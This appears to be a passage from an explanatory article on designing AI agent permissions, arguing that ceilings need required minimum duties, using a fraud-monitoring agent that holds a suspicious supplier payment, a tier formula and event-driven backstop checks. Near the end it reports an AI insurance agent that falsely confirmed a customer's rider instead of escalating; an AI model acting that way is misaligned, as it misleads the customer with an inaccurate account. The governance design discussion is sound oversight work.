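Limiting an agent that exists to prevent harm can allow that harm to happen. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that monitors outgoing supplier payments. At 1:50 a.m. it finds that someone has changed a supplier's bank details and scheduled a $40,000 payment for 2:00. At Execute, the agent can hold the payment until a person checks it in the morning. At Propose, it can only request a hold, and the payment goes out if nobody sees the request by 2:00. Holding a legitimate payment would delay the supplier's money by several hours, but if the payment is fraudulent, the retailer could lose $40,000 because the agent was limited to Propose.

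Agents may already do urgent work outside finance. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, Anthropic found a group in which agents responded to fire emergencies, although it couldn't tell whether any particular action was real or simulated.

The economists' model gives the same result when the delegate is too passive. If the delegate prefers actions 0.25 lower than the right one, the expected loss under full freedom is still 0.0625. A cap at 0.5 raises the loss to 0.083, because it further limits a delegate who already does too little. A minimum of 0.25 lowers the loss to 0.042, as much as the best cap does for the overactive delegate.

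#### Why a ceiling can't express a duty

A ceiling is a set of permitted actions, and an agent complies by staying inside it. An agent that does nothing complies with every ceiling, and a project may narrow its agent's authority to nothing. A ceiling therefore cannot make the fraud agent hold a payment, or stop a project from removing the agent's power to hold one.

The enterprise needs to set a minimum as well. Let *M* be the actions that the agent must always be able to take, and let each *P* be the set that a layer permits. The settings are valid if

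*M* ⊆ *P*(project) ⊆ *P*(domain) ⊆ *P*(enterprise)

Each layer may narrow what it inherits, but only down to the minimum, *M*. A lower layer may add to the minimum if the ceilings above it permit the addition. When two layers set different minimums, the software takes the union, because the agent has to be able to meet both. If a minimum contains something that a ceiling forbids, no valid setting exists. The software should then reject the configuration and refer the conflict to a person, because clamping the minimum to the ceiling would silently remove the duty.

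The minimum must also survive a temporary downgrade. For a required action,

effective tier = max(required tier, min(all ceilings, tier that current conditions support))

provided that the required tier is within every ceiling. If the order database fails, the retailer may reduce refunds to Propose while payment holds stay at Execute. This is risky if the failure affects the fraud data itself, since the agent might then hold every payment. For that case, the retailer needs a fallback that it has chosen in advance, such as holding only payments to recently changed accounts and calling someone.

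#### Making sure the agent acts

Permission to hold a payment doesn't ensure that the agent will hold it. An enforcement point can't help much, because it checks requests, and an agent that overlooks a fraud sends no request. The retailer needs a separate check that starts from the event rather than from the agent's request. For example, an ordinary program could list every payment to an account that changed in the past week, and require either a hold or a recorded reason for releasing the payment. Two minutes before the payment is due, the program would place the hold itself if it found neither.

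The AI insurance agent that confirmed a rider the customer didn't have also had no specified duty to follow when it couldn't verify a detail. Subbarayalu says that escalating to a human reviewer would have been safer than assuming. A lower ceiling could have stopped the false confirmation, but the customer would still have had no answer. Requiring the agent to pass unverified questions to a person addresses both problems, if someone is available to receive them.

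Duties need limits too, since a false alarm can harm an honest supplier and an attacker might trigger alarms on purpose. The retailer could let the agent hold one payment at a time, for 12 hours at most, with no power to cancel it or change the bank details. A daily limit is harder to apply to holds than to refunds. If the software refused every hold after the twentieth, an attacker could set off 20 false alarms and then submit the fraudulent payment. The twentieth hold should instead bring in a person, while the agent keeps holding suspicious payments.
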